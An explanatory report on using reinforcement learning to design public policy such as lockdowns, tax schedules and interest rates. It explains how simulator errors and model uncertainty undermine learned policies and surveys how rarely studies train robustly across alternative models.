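# Robust reinforcement learning for public policy: how training can account for errors in the simulator, and why it rarely does

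## What does it mean to design public policy with reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever raised the score. Most people know it from games such as Go, but a smaller body of research, much of it since 2020, applies it to government decisions such as how strict restrictions should be in an epidemic, how steeply tax rates should rise with income, and when a central bank should raise interest rates. Trial and error on a real population would be slow and cruel, so the program learns in a simulator, a computer program that imitates the population and its response to public measures.

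### A ministry with two choices

Suppose a health ministry decides every Monday whether to leave the country open for the week or impose restrictions. Researchers have trained programs to make similar decisions. In *Deep reinforcement learning for large-scale epidemic control* (2020), the program opens or closes schools one week at a time, and in *Optimising Lockdown Policies for Epidemic Control using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), it chooses between locking down and staying open over a simulated year. The example below is much simpler than either and uses made-up numbers that a reader can check by hand.

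At the start of each week, infections are either low or high. This is the *state*, which is what the decision-maker needs to know about the situation. The *action* is the measure for the week, either open or restrict. The *reward* is a number that scores how the week went. A week of high infections subtracts 9 points and a week of restrictions subtracts 3, so the rewards are all zero or negative. The *transition probabilities* are the chances of each state next week, given this week's state and action.

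| Infections now | Measure | Reward this week | Chance of high infections next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Open | 0 | 25% |
| Low | Restrict | −3 | 10% |
| High | Open | −9 | 90% |
| High | Restrict | −12 | 50% |

Mathematicians call a problem in this form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next may depend on the current state and action, but not on how that state came about. Epidemics may not meet this condition, because how fast infections climb depends on how many people already have immunity, which the states "low" and "high" leave out. Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues (2025), in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19*, simulate fourteen groups of people, but one of their two controllers receives only the number of occupied intensive-care beds, sorted into bands. They acknowledge that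 this breaks the Markov assumption behind the usual proofs that learning settles down, and they rely on experiments to show that it does.

Setting the reward requires political judgment. Someone has to decide, for example, that a week of restrictions is a third as bad as a week of high infections, because the mathematics doesn't determine this. Iannucci and colleagues set their penalty for restrictions through experiments on synthetic data, then refined it with epidemiologists.

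The ministry also cares about later weeks. A *discount factor*, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every week of delay. With γ = 0.8, a point lost next week counts as 0.8 of a point today, and a point lost ten weeks from now counts as about 0.11. The discounted sum of all the rewards is the *return*. Economists use the discount factor to express how patient somebody is, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, while people who work on reinforcement learning often treat it as a setting to tune, which conveniently keeps infinite sums finite. In public decisions, choosing the discount factor is also a value judgement. A weekly factor of 0.8 is far too low for a real ministry, and this example uses it only to keep the numbers round.

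The *value function* V gives the return the ministry can expect from each state onwards. For a ministry that always acts as well as possible, the values satisfy the Bellman equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman set out in the 1950s:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here s is the current state, a is the action, r is the reward, s′ is a possible state next week, and P is the probability of that state. The value of a state is this week's reward plus the discounted average value of next week's state, under the action that makes this total largest.

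For the ministry, the equation has one solution, with values of −15 when infections are low and −30 when they are high. When infections are high, restricting gives −12 + 0.8 × (0.5 × −15 + 0.5 × −30) = −30, while staying open gives −9 + 0.8 × (0.1 × −15 + 0.9 × −30) = −31.8. So the ministry should restrict, even though restricting makes the current week worse. When infections are low, the same calculation gives −15 for staying open and −16.2 for restricting, so the ministry should stay open.

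The table is enough to compute the values without any learning. One can guess zero for both values, use that guess to calculate the right-hand side of the equation, and repeat with the result; each pass cuts the largest error to at most 0.8 of what it was. Reinforcement learning is useful when nobody can write the table down, either because there are millions of states or because the probabilities are implicit in simulator code that can be run but doesn't list them.

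Q-learning, one of the methods that Iannucci and colleagues use, keeps an estimate of the return for each pair of state and action. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the simulator produces a week with high infections, restrictions, a reward of −12 and low infections afterwards. The algorithm calculates a target, which is −12 plus 0.8 times the best current estimate for the low state. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards this target, perhaps a tenth, from 0 to −1.2. After enough simulated weeks, the estimates for the high state settle near −30 and −31.8, provided the program keeps trying both actions and takes smaller and smaller steps. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the list of estimates with a neural network. This makes large problems feasible, but learning is no longer guaranteed in general to converge on the right answer.

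The same terms apply beyond public health, to taxation, climate, monetary policy and the allocation of public services. In *The AI Economist* (2022), by Zheng, Trott and colleagues, the action sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of a tax year, and the reward is the gain in social welfare. In Rawat's central-bank version, the state consists of inflation, unemployment, the current interest rate and the gap between actual and sustainable output. The action changes the interest rate slightly, and the reward penalises departures from 2 per cent inflation and 4.5 per cent unemployment. In one climate simulator, regions choose how much to save and how far to cut emissions in each five-year step. Allocation covers who gets a scarce school place or a share of a common good; *Deep mechanism design* discusses a planner that uses incentives to stop people from exhausting a shared resource.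 In all of these, the planner acts on people, who notice what it does and respond.

### Words with two meanings

"Policy" has two meanings in this field. In ordinary speech and in economics, a policy is a public measure such as a tax schedule or a closure order. In reinforcement learning, it is the rule that maps what a program observes to what it does. "Restrict when infections are high, otherwise stay open" is a policy in the technical sense, while the restrictions themselves are policy in the ordinary sense. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two in a footnote. In this report, a *learned policy* is always the rule, and the *planner* is the learner that represents the public authority.

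Rawat explains that economists use "policy evaluation" to mean studying how people respond once a government changes a rule. In reinforcement learning, it means computing the expected return of a decision rule, usually while holding the environment fixed. An official who hears that a team has "evaluated the policy" may therefore believe that the team tested how people would respond, when it only made an assumption about this.

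### Where the simulator's numbers come from

The classic epidemic simulator divides the population into compartments (susceptible, exposed, infectious, recovered) and uses formulas to move people between them. New infections per day equal β × S × I / N, where S is the number of susceptible people, I is the number of infectious people, N is the total population, and β is a transmission rate that restrictions reduce.

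An *agent-based model* simulates individual people, firms or regions, and social outcomes emerge from their interactions. These simulated entities are the model's "agents", whereas in reinforcement learning the agent is the learning program. The simulator in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation policies* (2020) places individuals at specific locations in a community, so the spread of disease depends on who meets whom and on the government's rules. Its developers wanted to test the regulations that governments were struggling with at the time, and found existing simulators too coarse. The drawback of a more detailed simulator is that each added detail requires another numerical value.

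*Calibration* means adjusting the simulator's parameters until its output matches observed data. (Machine learning has an unrelated use of the word, for whether events forecast at 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time.) Trott and colleagues fitted their model of the American epidemic to data up to November 2020 and held back December's data to check it. Each state had its own parameters for how transmission responded to restrictions, but the fitting procedure pulled them towards a common pattern so that noise in one state's figures would not dominate.

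The result is usually a single best-estimate version of the simulator, called the *nominal model*. Suppose the ministry's 50 per cent was estimated in this way from an earlier lockdown. In ordinary training, the simulator uses that same figure in every practice week when the planner imposes restrictions while infections are high, so no amount of practice inside the simulator can reveal that the figure is wrong.

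### When the citizens learn too

So far the population has followed fixed probabilities. Rawat calls this the single-planner approach, in which there is one learner and the rest of society is its fixed environment. In *two-level learning*, the simulated people also learn, each with their own reward. Simulated residents who weigh wages against the risk of illness might stay at home before any order is issued, or go out despite it in its fourth week. The 50 per cent figure would then result from their choices instead of being an input.

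The appeal of this approach is that it offers an answer to the Lucas critique, an old objection to policy modelling named after the economist Robert Lucas. Relationships in past data reflect how people behaved under past rules, and people may behave differently once the rules change. Zheng and colleagues write that their framework avoids this problem by design, because the simulated citizens adapt to every tax schedule the planner tries. That is true inside the simulation, but these citizens are assumed to be rational and pursue goals that the researchers wrote for them, so actual taxpayers may not adapt in the same way.

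Training runs as two nested loops. In the inner loop, citizens adjust their work to raise their own after-tax well-being at the current tax rates. In the outer loop, the planner adjusts the rates to raise social welfare, given how the citizens now behave. Each side's adjustments change the other's problem, and Zheng and colleagues show that the planner's score swings widely early in training. To counter this, they use a curriculum that starts the citizens in an easy economy without taxes and then phases the taxes in. They also use entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping choices somewhat random, so that neither side commits too early. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that even with such aids, there are few theoretical guarantees that the two sides reach an exact equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its behaviour.

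### Chance, doubt and distribution shift

Developers typically use a learned policy without updating it after training. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the probabilities of events in training and in use; *DR-SAC* (2025), a paper on a robust learning algorithm, notes that the rewards may differ as well. Suppose the public tires of restrictions and complies less, so that the chance of infections staying high under restrictions is 80 per cent instead of 50. The learned policy still restricts whenever infections are high, and its expected return from that state falls from −30 to about −42.9. A ministry that never restricted would get −37.5. With everything else in the table unchanged, never restricting becomes the better rule once the chance exceeds 70 per cent. A ministry that estimates the chance at 50 per cent, give or take 25 points, therefore cannot tell which rule is better.

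That is *model uncertainty*, and it differs from chance. In *Decision-making under model misspecification*, a study of climate targets, Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026) separate risk within a model, ambiguity across several candidate models, and misspecification, the possibility that none of the candidates is adequate. If the ministry knows the figure is 50 per cent, next week's infections are a matter of risk, like a coin toss. If it cannot tell whether the figure is 50 or 80 per cent, it faces ambiguity. The pandemic simulator of Trott and colleagues is an example of misspecification. It contains a single variant of the virus, and no choice of transmission rate would make it produce a second. It also assumes that nobody catches the disease twice and that vaccination gives full immunity.

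Simulating more weeks averages out risk but does not reduce the other kinds of uncertainty. Iannucci and colleagues address ambiguity by keeping a set of plausible parameter values, updating it as intensive-care data arrive, and training on draws from it. It is still hard to say how large the uncertainty is. Manski, an economist who studies decisions under uncertainty, complained in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* that people recognised the uncertainties about the disease and about behaviour in words but had not measured them well.

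### Two uses of "distributional"

Two research programmes with nearly the same name address different problems. *Distributional robustness* deals with uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its aim as a policy that still performs well when the environment in use deviates from the nominal one. The ministry might treat every figure from 40 to 80 per cent as possible and ask which rule has the best expected return in the worst case. A modified, "robust" Bellman equation can answer that question. A robust rule can be lenient. In this example it is never to restrict, because at 80 per cent the restrictions cost more than they save.

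*Distributional reinforcement learning* keeps the same probabilities but learns the whole distribution of the return instead of its average. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) proposed this approach in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it is useful in practice because two actions can have the same expected return and very different risks. A certain 100 and a coin flip between 0 and 200 have the same average, but few finance ministers would treat them alike. For the health ministry, the method would show how often bad luck alone leads to months of high infections, assuming that the 50 per cent figure is exactly right. If the true figure is 80 per cent, the distribution and its average would both be wrong.

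The two sometimes overlap. Rawat notes that optimising the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes under one model is equivalent to a robust problem in which an adversary reweights the transition probabilities. So a planner that guards against bad luck also gets some protection against bad estimates. But reweighting only shifts probability among events the nominal model already allows, so an event that the model gives zero probability, such as that second variant, stays at zero.

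## Which public policies have been optimised this way, and how was uncertainty handled?

Researchers have trained planners to set taxes and interest rates, cut emissions and restrict daily life in epidemics. In almost every project, the learned policy beats the rules or historical decisions that the team chose for comparison. The teams usually make this comparison inside the simulator in which the planner trained, so the reported gains may not hold if the simulator is wrong.

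A team that doubts one of its simulator's numbers can train only on its best estimate. It can also vary the number after training to see how the results change, which is called *sensitivity analysis*. *Robust training* instead optimises the policy over several plausible values from the start. In the health ministry's case, sensitivity analysis would show how much worse the learned rule performs when people comply less, but wouldn't change the rule. Robust training would produce the lenient rule instead.

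### Taxes, climate, interest rates and epidemics

Zheng and colleagues trained a tax planner in an invented economy where four simulated people gather materials, trade and build. Its tax schedule scored 8 per cent higher on a measure of total well-being, weighted towards the poor, than one from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which the team fitted to the same economy. In a simpler economy where Saez's formula gives the exact optimum, the planner found the same answer. That is good evidence that the learning procedure works, but it doesn't show whether the simulated people resemble real taxpayers.

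*TaxAI* (Mi et al., 2024) used a larger simulation, with up to ten thousand households in an economy calibrated to American data. Seven learning algorithms achieved higher welfare in this simulation than two conventional methods, and the households learned to avoid tax. In a 2025 successor by Mi and colleagues, the government moves first and a very large population of identical households responds. The successor uses a mean-field model, in which each household reacts to the population's average behaviour instead of to every other household.

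In the climate simulator RICE-N, which has no central planner, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let regions learn to negotiate under two sets of rules. In one, pairs of regions exchange offers of emission cuts. In the other, regions can form a club with a common minimum cut and put tariffs on outsiders. Both sets of rules reduced warming but slightly lowered production. JUSTICE, by Biswas and colleagues (2025), covers 57 regions that share two goals, lower temperature and higher output. The team ran training one hundred times with different weights on the two goals. Varying the weights explores disagreement about values, not uncertainty about how the climate or the economy works.

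In a comparison of nine learning methods for setting interest rates, using American data from 1955 to 2025, the simplest kind, which stores its estimates in a table, did best. Some of the nine estimate their own uncertainty, but all were trained in the same fitted model of the economy. Khundadze and Semmler (2025) trained a planner for a eurozone with a northern and a southern bloc. It handled shocks that hit the blocs unequally better than a conventional controller did, which is protection against risk but not against errors in the model.

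*LLM Economist* (Karten et al., 2025) uses language models as both the workers and the planner. The workers have profiles based on census statistics and decide how much to work. The planner proposes tax brackets and revises them based on the results. The main uncertainty is whether a language model imitates real workers faithfully, which no single parameter captures.

Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026) describe thirteen studies in a literature review, *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*. In one of them, PaCAR, Guo and colleagues simulate more than ten million people. In another, by Wan and colleagues, the policy chooses between three levels of restriction every week for six Chinese cities. In *Neetyabhas*, which the review does not cover, Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues (2026) train an epidemic planner while a second learner distorts its orders.

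The economic and climate projects in the table below come mainly from Rawat's survey, and the epidemic ones mostly from Bolshov and Chumachenko's review. "None mentioned" means that Rawat's summary of a project describes no testing or training across alternative models, though the team may have done some.

| Project | What the learners decide | Simulator | Reported result | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
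| Zheng and colleagues | Income tax rates | Four people in an invented economy | Welfare 8% higher than under Saez's formula | None mentioned |
| TaxAI | Taxes and transfers | Up to 10,000 households, calibrated to US data | Higher welfare than two conventional methods | None mentioned |
| RICE-N | Emission cuts and tariffs | Regional climate and economy | Less warming, slightly lower production | None mentioned |
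| JUSTICE | Climate policy in 57 regions | Regional economy with a climate emulator | A set of trade-offs between temperature and output | None mentioned |
| Nine central-bank learners | Interest rate | Linear model fitted to US data | Table-based learning beat deep learning and a standard rule | None mentioned |
| Hinterlang and Tänzer | Interest rate | Two models fitted to US data | Loss up to 45% below the historical figure | Tested after training, in eleven models |
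| Trott and colleagues | State restrictions, federal payments | Epidemic and economy fitted to 2020 data | Federal welfare 4.7% higher | Tested after training, on a grid |
| PaCAR | Restriction level | Over 10 million people | Outbreak in King County over in 41 days, against 118–141 under other policies | Tested with varying transmission |
| Wan and colleagues | Restriction level | Compartments, six Chinese cities | Fewer infections and lower economic losses than simple rules | Included in planning |
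| Venugopalan and colleagues | Lockdown and vaccination dates | 1,000 people who also learn | Better than ordinary training under high noise, similar under low noise | Partly included in training |

The percentages cannot be ranked against each other because each team chose its own measure of success and its own baseline. An 8 per cent gain over a tax formula and a 45 per cent cut in a central bank's loss measure different things. The projects by Trott and colleagues and by Hinterlang and Tänzer are worth examining closely because both teams took model uncertainty seriously and published enough detail to show what testing after training can reveal.

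### A pandemic planner and its sensitivity grid

Trott and colleagues trained policies for the state and federal governments together. The fifty American states and Washington, D.C. each choose one of ten levels of restriction and can change it at most once every 28 days. The federal planner chooses a daily payment of up to about $55 per resident and revises it every 90 days. These payments partly offset lost income, so states have less reason to avoid strict measures.

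Two fitted relationships determine most of the simulator's behaviour. In each state, the transmission rate changes linearly with the level of restriction after a delay of 29 days, the lag at which the team found the strongest correlation. Unemployment rises when a state tightens its restrictions, and the effect then fades. The simulator followed the broad course of the pandemic but left most of the variation in deaths unexplained. Given the historical restrictions, it accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in unemployment and 39 per cent of the variation in deaths in the 2020 data. For the first four months of 2021, which were not used in the fitting, the figures were 54 and 35 per cent.

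Each government's welfare is a weighted sum of a health index, based on deaths, and an economic index, based on output. Nobody knows what weights the actual governments had in mind, so the team inferred the weights that would make each government's actual results look like the best available compromise. This is fairly generous to the governments, since it judges them by goals that fit their own decisions.

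The learned policies imposed stricter restrictions at the start of the outbreak and relaxed them faster. By the end of April 2021, the simulation had considerably fewer deaths but higher average unemployment than under the historical policies. Federal welfare was 4.7 per cent higher, and welfare improved for 33 of the 51 state-level actors. Part of the difference between the federal and state results comes from federal payments, which were 35 billion dollars on average under the learned policy and 630 billion under the historical one. A state counts a federal payment as a gain, while the federal government also counts the cost of borrowing for it.

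The planner also benefits from hindsight, because it sets policy from March 2020 in a simulator fitted to data from the whole of that year, which no official had at the time. Trott and colleagues defend using these data as a stand-in for the scientific estimates and experience that real officials could draw on.

For the sensitivity analysis, the researchers multiplied the two fitted responses by constants. They varied the response of transmission to restrictions from 0.85 to 1.15 times its estimate, and the response of unemployment from 0.5 to 1.5 times. Training had used only the estimates themselves. For each combination of multipliers, they simulated the learned policies and the historical decisions and compared federal welfare. The learned policies produced higher welfare for most combinations, but their advantage disappeared when the two responses were far from their estimates.

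This test is informative, and many projects have nothing like it, but it is easier to pass than it looks. The learned policies observe infections and unemployment, so they adjust when the multipliers change, while the historical decisions stay the same. If restrictions had done less to slow the virus in 2020, governors would have seen more infections and presumably changed course too. Part of the learned policies' advantage on the grid may therefore come from holding the historical decisions fixed.

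The grid also changes only the strength of two relationships, without changing their form. Trott and colleagues describe such perturbations as a proxy for fitting errors, noisy data and potentially misspecification. But in their simulator a given level of restriction always has the same effect, however long the pandemic has lasted, and they acknowledge that real compliance may wear out. Multiplying the response by 0.85 weakens restrictions from the first day, so it can't represent restrictions that work at first and fail months later.

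The larger gap is that the study has no robustly trained planner for comparison. An official can use the grid to see where the learned policy still outperforms the historical one, but not whether training across the same grid would have produced a policy that held up better at the edges. The paper does list domain randomisation (training on simulators with randomly drawn parameters) and adversarial methods among the ways to improve robustness.

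### An interest-rate rule in eleven other economies

In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) went further than changing a model's parameter values and tested their learned rules in models with different equations.

They used quarterly American data from 1987 to 2007 to fit two models of how inflation and output respond to the interest rate. One is linear and the other is a small neural network, which fits the data better, with an average squared error of 0.091 against 0.122 for the linear model. A simulated central bank then learned to set the interest rate in each model. Its reward equally penalises the squared distance of inflation from 2 per cent and the square of the output gap (the percentage by which output differs from its sustainable level).

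Of the six resulting rules, four are linear formulas similar to the Taylor rule, which the economist John Taylor put forward in 1993 as a description of how the American central bank behaves. With i for the interest rate, π for inflation and y for the output gap, all in per cent, the Taylor rule is

$$i = 1 + 1.5\,\pi + 0.5\,y$$

The simplest rule learned in the neural-network economy is

$$i = 0.86 + 1.35\,\pi + 0.78\,y$$

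with a floor at zero. If inflation is at 2 per cent and output is 2 per cent below its sustainable level, the Taylor rule sets a rate of 3 per cent and the learned rule sets 2 per cent. The learned rule responds more to a slump and slightly less to inflation. Another version of each rule also uses the previous quarter's inflation and output gap.

Hinterlang and Tänzer replayed the twenty years under each rule, keeping the estimated historical shocks unchanged. The loss, defined as the average of the two squared deviations, was 1.91 for the actual outcomes. In the neural-network economy, the best learned rule, itself a small neural network, cut the loss by 45 per cent, to 1.04. In the linear economy, the best learned rule cut it by only 6 per cent, to 1.80. Both economies were fitted to the same twenty years of data, so most of the 45 per cent gain depends on which fitted model one believes.

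The Taylor rule's results differ even more, with a loss of 1.96 in the linear economy and 7.36 in the neural network. This is partly because a higher interest rate *raises* inflation in the network when output is below its sustainable level, contrary to what economists normally expect. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that this may reflect the events of the 1990s, when inflation fell for other reasons while the economy recovered.

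Both fitted models also assume that people do not change their behaviour when the central bank changes its rule. For a harder test, the team used eleven published models of the economy, three from before the 2008 financial crisis and eight from after it. They range from models with a handful of equations to an International Monetary Fund model that links six economies. In most of them, households and firms look ahead and take the central bank's rule into account.

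The team put each linear rule into each model and calculated the long-run variances of inflation and output. It divided these by the variances under the Taylor rule and averaged the results over the eleven models. An average below 1 means more stability than under the Taylor rule.

| Learned rule | Loss in its own fitted economy | Inflation variance, eleven models | Output variance, eleven models | Average of the two |
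|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear economy, current values only | 1.80 | 0.43 | 1.34 | 0.88 |
| Linear economy, with last quarter's values | 1.87 | 0.39 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| Neural-network economy, current values only | 1.18 | 1.54 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Neural-network economy, with last quarter's values | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Only the last rule beats the Taylor rule on both inflation and output. The third is worse than the Taylor rule overall. In each fitted economy, the rule that used only current values had a lower loss than its partner, but it did worse than its partner in the eleven other models. A team that chose its rule by performance in the training simulator would have chosen the less robust rule both times.

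The learned rules are also a little less impressive than the comparison with the Taylor rule alone suggests. An existing hand-written rule that responds more strongly to inflation, with a coefficient of 2 instead of 1.5, averaged 0.85 on the same measure, better than two of the four learned rules. The last rule in the table gets its good average from the eight post-crisis models, where its figure is 0.74. Across the three older models its figure is 1.00, no better than the Taylor rule.

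Hinterlang and Tänzer conclude that their learned rules are robust. That seems fair, at least on average, for the two rules that use last quarter's values, but too strong for the other two. The neural-network rules, which had the lowest losses in the fitted economy, were not tested in the eleven models, because those models use linear or linearised equations and a nonlinear rule would have required a more complicated solution method. The 45 per cent improvement therefore comes from a rule whose performance in any other model is unknown.

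The team also calculated the best linear rule for each model separately, which was possible for nine of the eleven. With last quarter's values included, these rules averaged 0.55. No central bank could use them, because it would have to know which model was true. But they give a rough idea of how much it matters whether a rule was designed for the economy it is used in.

### How rare is robust training?

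Bolshov and Chumachenko systematically searched four databases in December 2025 for journal articles that use deep reinforcement learning to choose restrictions during epidemics. They kept ten of 512 records and found three more studies in reference lists. Eleven of the thirteen studies report some kind of sensitivity analysis, so researchers in this field do consider uncertainty.

Two of the studies ran useful checks on their simulators, but these checks do not show how a learned policy performs when the simulator is wrong. One examined how stable its parameter estimates were, and the other examined how population density affects contacts between people. Other studies come closer. A study that simulated Shenzhen varied the basic reproduction number (the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune) from 2.0 to 6.5. Wan and colleagues replaced one type of epidemic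 model with another and also tried the parameters of a less infectious influenza virus.

Bolshov and Chumachenko find that current research lacks training methods that optimise for worst-case rather than average performance. Among the thirteen studies, Wan and colleagues come closest. Their planner updates a probability distribution over the epidemic's parameters as data arrive and uses it to simulate possible futures. This accounts for uncertainty in the parameters but does not plan for the worst case.

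None of the thirteen studies used worst-case training, but that is weak evidence about the whole field. Even in a random sample of thirteen, finding no case would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true share of about one in five. The sample was also not random, because the search covered English-language journals, required terms related to agents or agent-based modelling, and left out studies about allocating resources. The search missed the work of Iannucci and colleagues, who train their intensive-care controller on draws from a set of plausible parameter values and so include model uncertainty in training.

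For taxes, climate and interest rates, the evidence is weaker still. Rawat's survey selects projects to explain how reinforcement learning is used in economics, not to count how they treat uncertainty. Its discussion of recurring problems in macroeconomic applications covers unproven convergence, multiple equilibria, sensitivity to training settings and neglect of the discount factor, but doesn't mention training across alternative models. This omission is consistent with the practice being uncommon, though individual papers may do it without the survey mentioning it.

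Some papers state their assumptions explicitly. *Context matters*, which uses reinforcement learning to produce readable rules for responding to outbreaks, states that it treats the model as known and suggests that a later version could include a measure of model uncertainty in the learner's state. Venugopalan and colleagues criticise earlier multi-level planners for assuming accurate observations and perfectly executed orders. They have a reason to stress this gap because they are proposing a remedy, but their criticism agrees with the review.

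A deliberate search found some exceptions. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) cites a 2025 workshop paper by Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues on using adversarial reinforcement learning to design robust policies in agent-based simulators. In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), Zhao and colleagues train tax policies against simulated citizens who may respond in unhelpful ways. Two members of that team, Trott and Zheng, also worked on the pandemic planner, which appeared the same summer and trained on a single fitted model, so unfamiliarity with robust training does not explain its absence from the pandemic study.

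The number of exceptions depends on how "robust" is defined. In the work of Venugopalan and colleagues, the second learner interferes with the planner's orders, to represent people who break lockdowns or refuse vaccines. The planner also keeps a range of estimates of how good each action is. But the table of age-specific infection risks stays the same throughout, so on a strict reading the planner is prepared for disobedience and bad measurements, but not for a different disease. Zhao and colleagues also address uncertain behaviour. If the term covers only training over several versions of the disease or the economy, there are fewer exceptions.

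These cases come from a search for work on robust training, so adding them to the table would make it look more common than it is. Robust training seems to be uncommon in this literature, though the evidence is decent for epidemic control and only suggestive elsewhere. Most published studies on epidemics do report some form of testing after training.

The rarity of accounting for model error is also specific to reinforcement learning. Economists who study monetary policy by other means have long worked on rules for a central bank whose model may be wrong. Hinterlang and Tänzer cite such research from around 2000 onwards, some of it based on Bayesian methods and some on robust control, an engineering approach to systems whose equations are uncertain. They nevertheless trained their own simulated central bank in one fitted economy at a time.

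## Why can the best policy in a simulator fail outside it?

In both of Hinterlang and Tänzer's fitted economies, the linear rule with the lower loss did worse than the other linear rule when both were tested in the eleven other models. A general reason to expect such results is that every simulator contains errors, and training searches for the highest-scoring policy, even if it scores well only because of those errors.

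### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is a wrong number in an otherwise reasonable equation. In early 2010, many European governments planned to cut spending or raise taxes, and forecasters had to estimate the fiscal multiplier, which is the short-run effect of such changes on output. *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (Blanchard and Leigh, 2013) compared the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 26 European economies with what happened in 2010 and 2011. For each extra percentage point of GDP in planned cuts and tax rises, output was about 1 per cent lower than forecast. The multipliers implicit in the forecasts were therefore probably too low by about 1, and a budget planner trained on them would have underestimated how much austerity reduces output.

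Blanchard and Leigh found no such error in forecasts from 1997 to 2008, so checking the multiplier against older data would not have helped. One likely reason is that interest rates were close to zero after the financial crisis, so central banks could not cut them to offset the effect of austerity. A parameter that is right for the calibration years can therefore be wrong when the policy is applied. Epidemic models have the same problem. Iannucci and colleagues point out that both transmission and the effect of restrictions change as the virus, public behaviour and vaccine coverage change.

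A simulator can also fit the data well while leaving important parameters undetermined. In *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* (Koenen, Balvert and colleagues, 2021), several sets of assumptions about the virus all produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions, but very different numbers of infected and immune people. A planner deciding when to reopen needs to know how many people are immune. The problem is worse in agent-based models, because they can have hundreds of parameters and only a few series of hospital and death figures to fit them to, as *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* explains.

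A simulator's equations can also leave out something important. Many epidemic simulators used in reinforcement learning assume that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, according to *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025). In such a simulator, closing schools and closing offices can differ only in how much they reduce the average transmission rate, so a planner trained there cannot learn that one protects older people better. To find structural errors like this, *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* recommends comparing the model with independent observations or other models.

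Behavioural errors are mistakes in how the simulator models people's responses to a measure. A tax planner might train on simulated workers who react to a higher tax rate only by working less, while real workers also move income into forms that are taxed less. The planner would then overestimate how much revenue a higher rate raises.

The last kind of error is in the planner's measurements of the world. Even with a perfect model of the economy, a central bank has to act on estimates of the output gap that economists later revise. In *Errors in the Measurement of the Output Gap*, Orphanides, Porter and colleagues (1999) studied the effects of such errors using the record of past revisions and the Federal Reserve's own model. They found that the errors made economic performance substantially worse, and that responding less to the output gap helped somewhat. Hinterlang and Tänzer's simplest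 neural-network rule instead responds more to the gap than the Taylor rule does, with a weight of 0.78 against 0.5. If the central bank's estimate of the gap is 2 points too low, the learned rule sets the interest rate 1.56 points too low, while the Taylor rule sets it 1 point too low.

A policy can also fail because its orders are not carried out as given. A simulated restriction starts everywhere on the day the planner chooses it, but a real one depends on regional officials and the police. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates five things that can change between training and use: the starting state, what the learner observes, how its choices are carried out, how the state changes, and the reward. In the paper's experiments and in published benchmarks, no learning method did best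 under every type of change, so a claim that a policy is "robust" means little unless it specifies which changes the policy was tested against. None of the studies used as illustrations in the paper tested faulty observation or faulty execution. That selection is too small to show how rare such tests are, and Venugopalan and colleagues did train a planner whose orders were distorted.

### A firm that learned to manipulate its market

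The error in a simulation is usually hard to measure because nobody knows the right answer. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium*, avoided this by choosing a problem that economists can solve without reinforcement learning. They used a standard search-and-matching model, in which firms pay to advertise vacancies and unemployed workers take time to find them, and set its parameters to match Japan's labour market. The model has one competitive equilibrium, with 0.78 vacancies per unemployed person, a ratio economists call market tightness.

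The learner in this study is a firm rather than a planner, and it chooses how many vacancies to post, with its profit as the reward. With a standard learning algorithm, labour-market tightness (the ratio of vacancies to unemployed workers) settled at about 0.1, an eighth of the correct value. The firm's profit was well above its equilibrium level, so the error did not come from a failure to optimise.

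In the economic theory, each firm is too small to affect the market. But the simulator calculated tightness from this one firm's vacancies, so the firm could keep wages down by posting fewer vacancies, as if it were the only employer. Chen and Zhang call this the *structural bias*.

Their *parametric bias* concerns the cost of a vacancy. In the equilibrium condition, this cost is proportional to r + λ, where r is the interest rate and λ is the share of jobs that end in each period. They argue that the learner in effect counts only λ, and so underestimates the cost by a factor of

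$$\frac{r+\lambda}{\lambda}=1+\frac{0.01}{0.0144}\approx 1.69$$

To correct the structural bias, they held tightness fixed while the firm learned, calculated the tightness that would result if all firms behaved the same way, and repeated this until the two figures matched. To correct the parametric bias, they multiplied the vacancy cost by 1.69. With both corrections, tightness settled near 0.78. When they corrected only the structural bias, the firm posted too many vacancies, and when they corrected only the parametric bias, it still held wages down and tightness stayed far too low.

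The explanation of the parametric bias is less convincing than the experiment. The condition with r + λ follows when a firm maximises profits discounted at the interest rate, and the learner's discount factor of 0.99 matches that rate almost exactly. A learner that solved this problem perfectly, with tightness fixed, would need no cost correction. Chen and Zhang derive the missing r from a formula for steady-state profit, which ignores the time it takes to reach the steady state. The bias may therefore come from the particular solution their algorithm converged on, and may not affect other learning methods.

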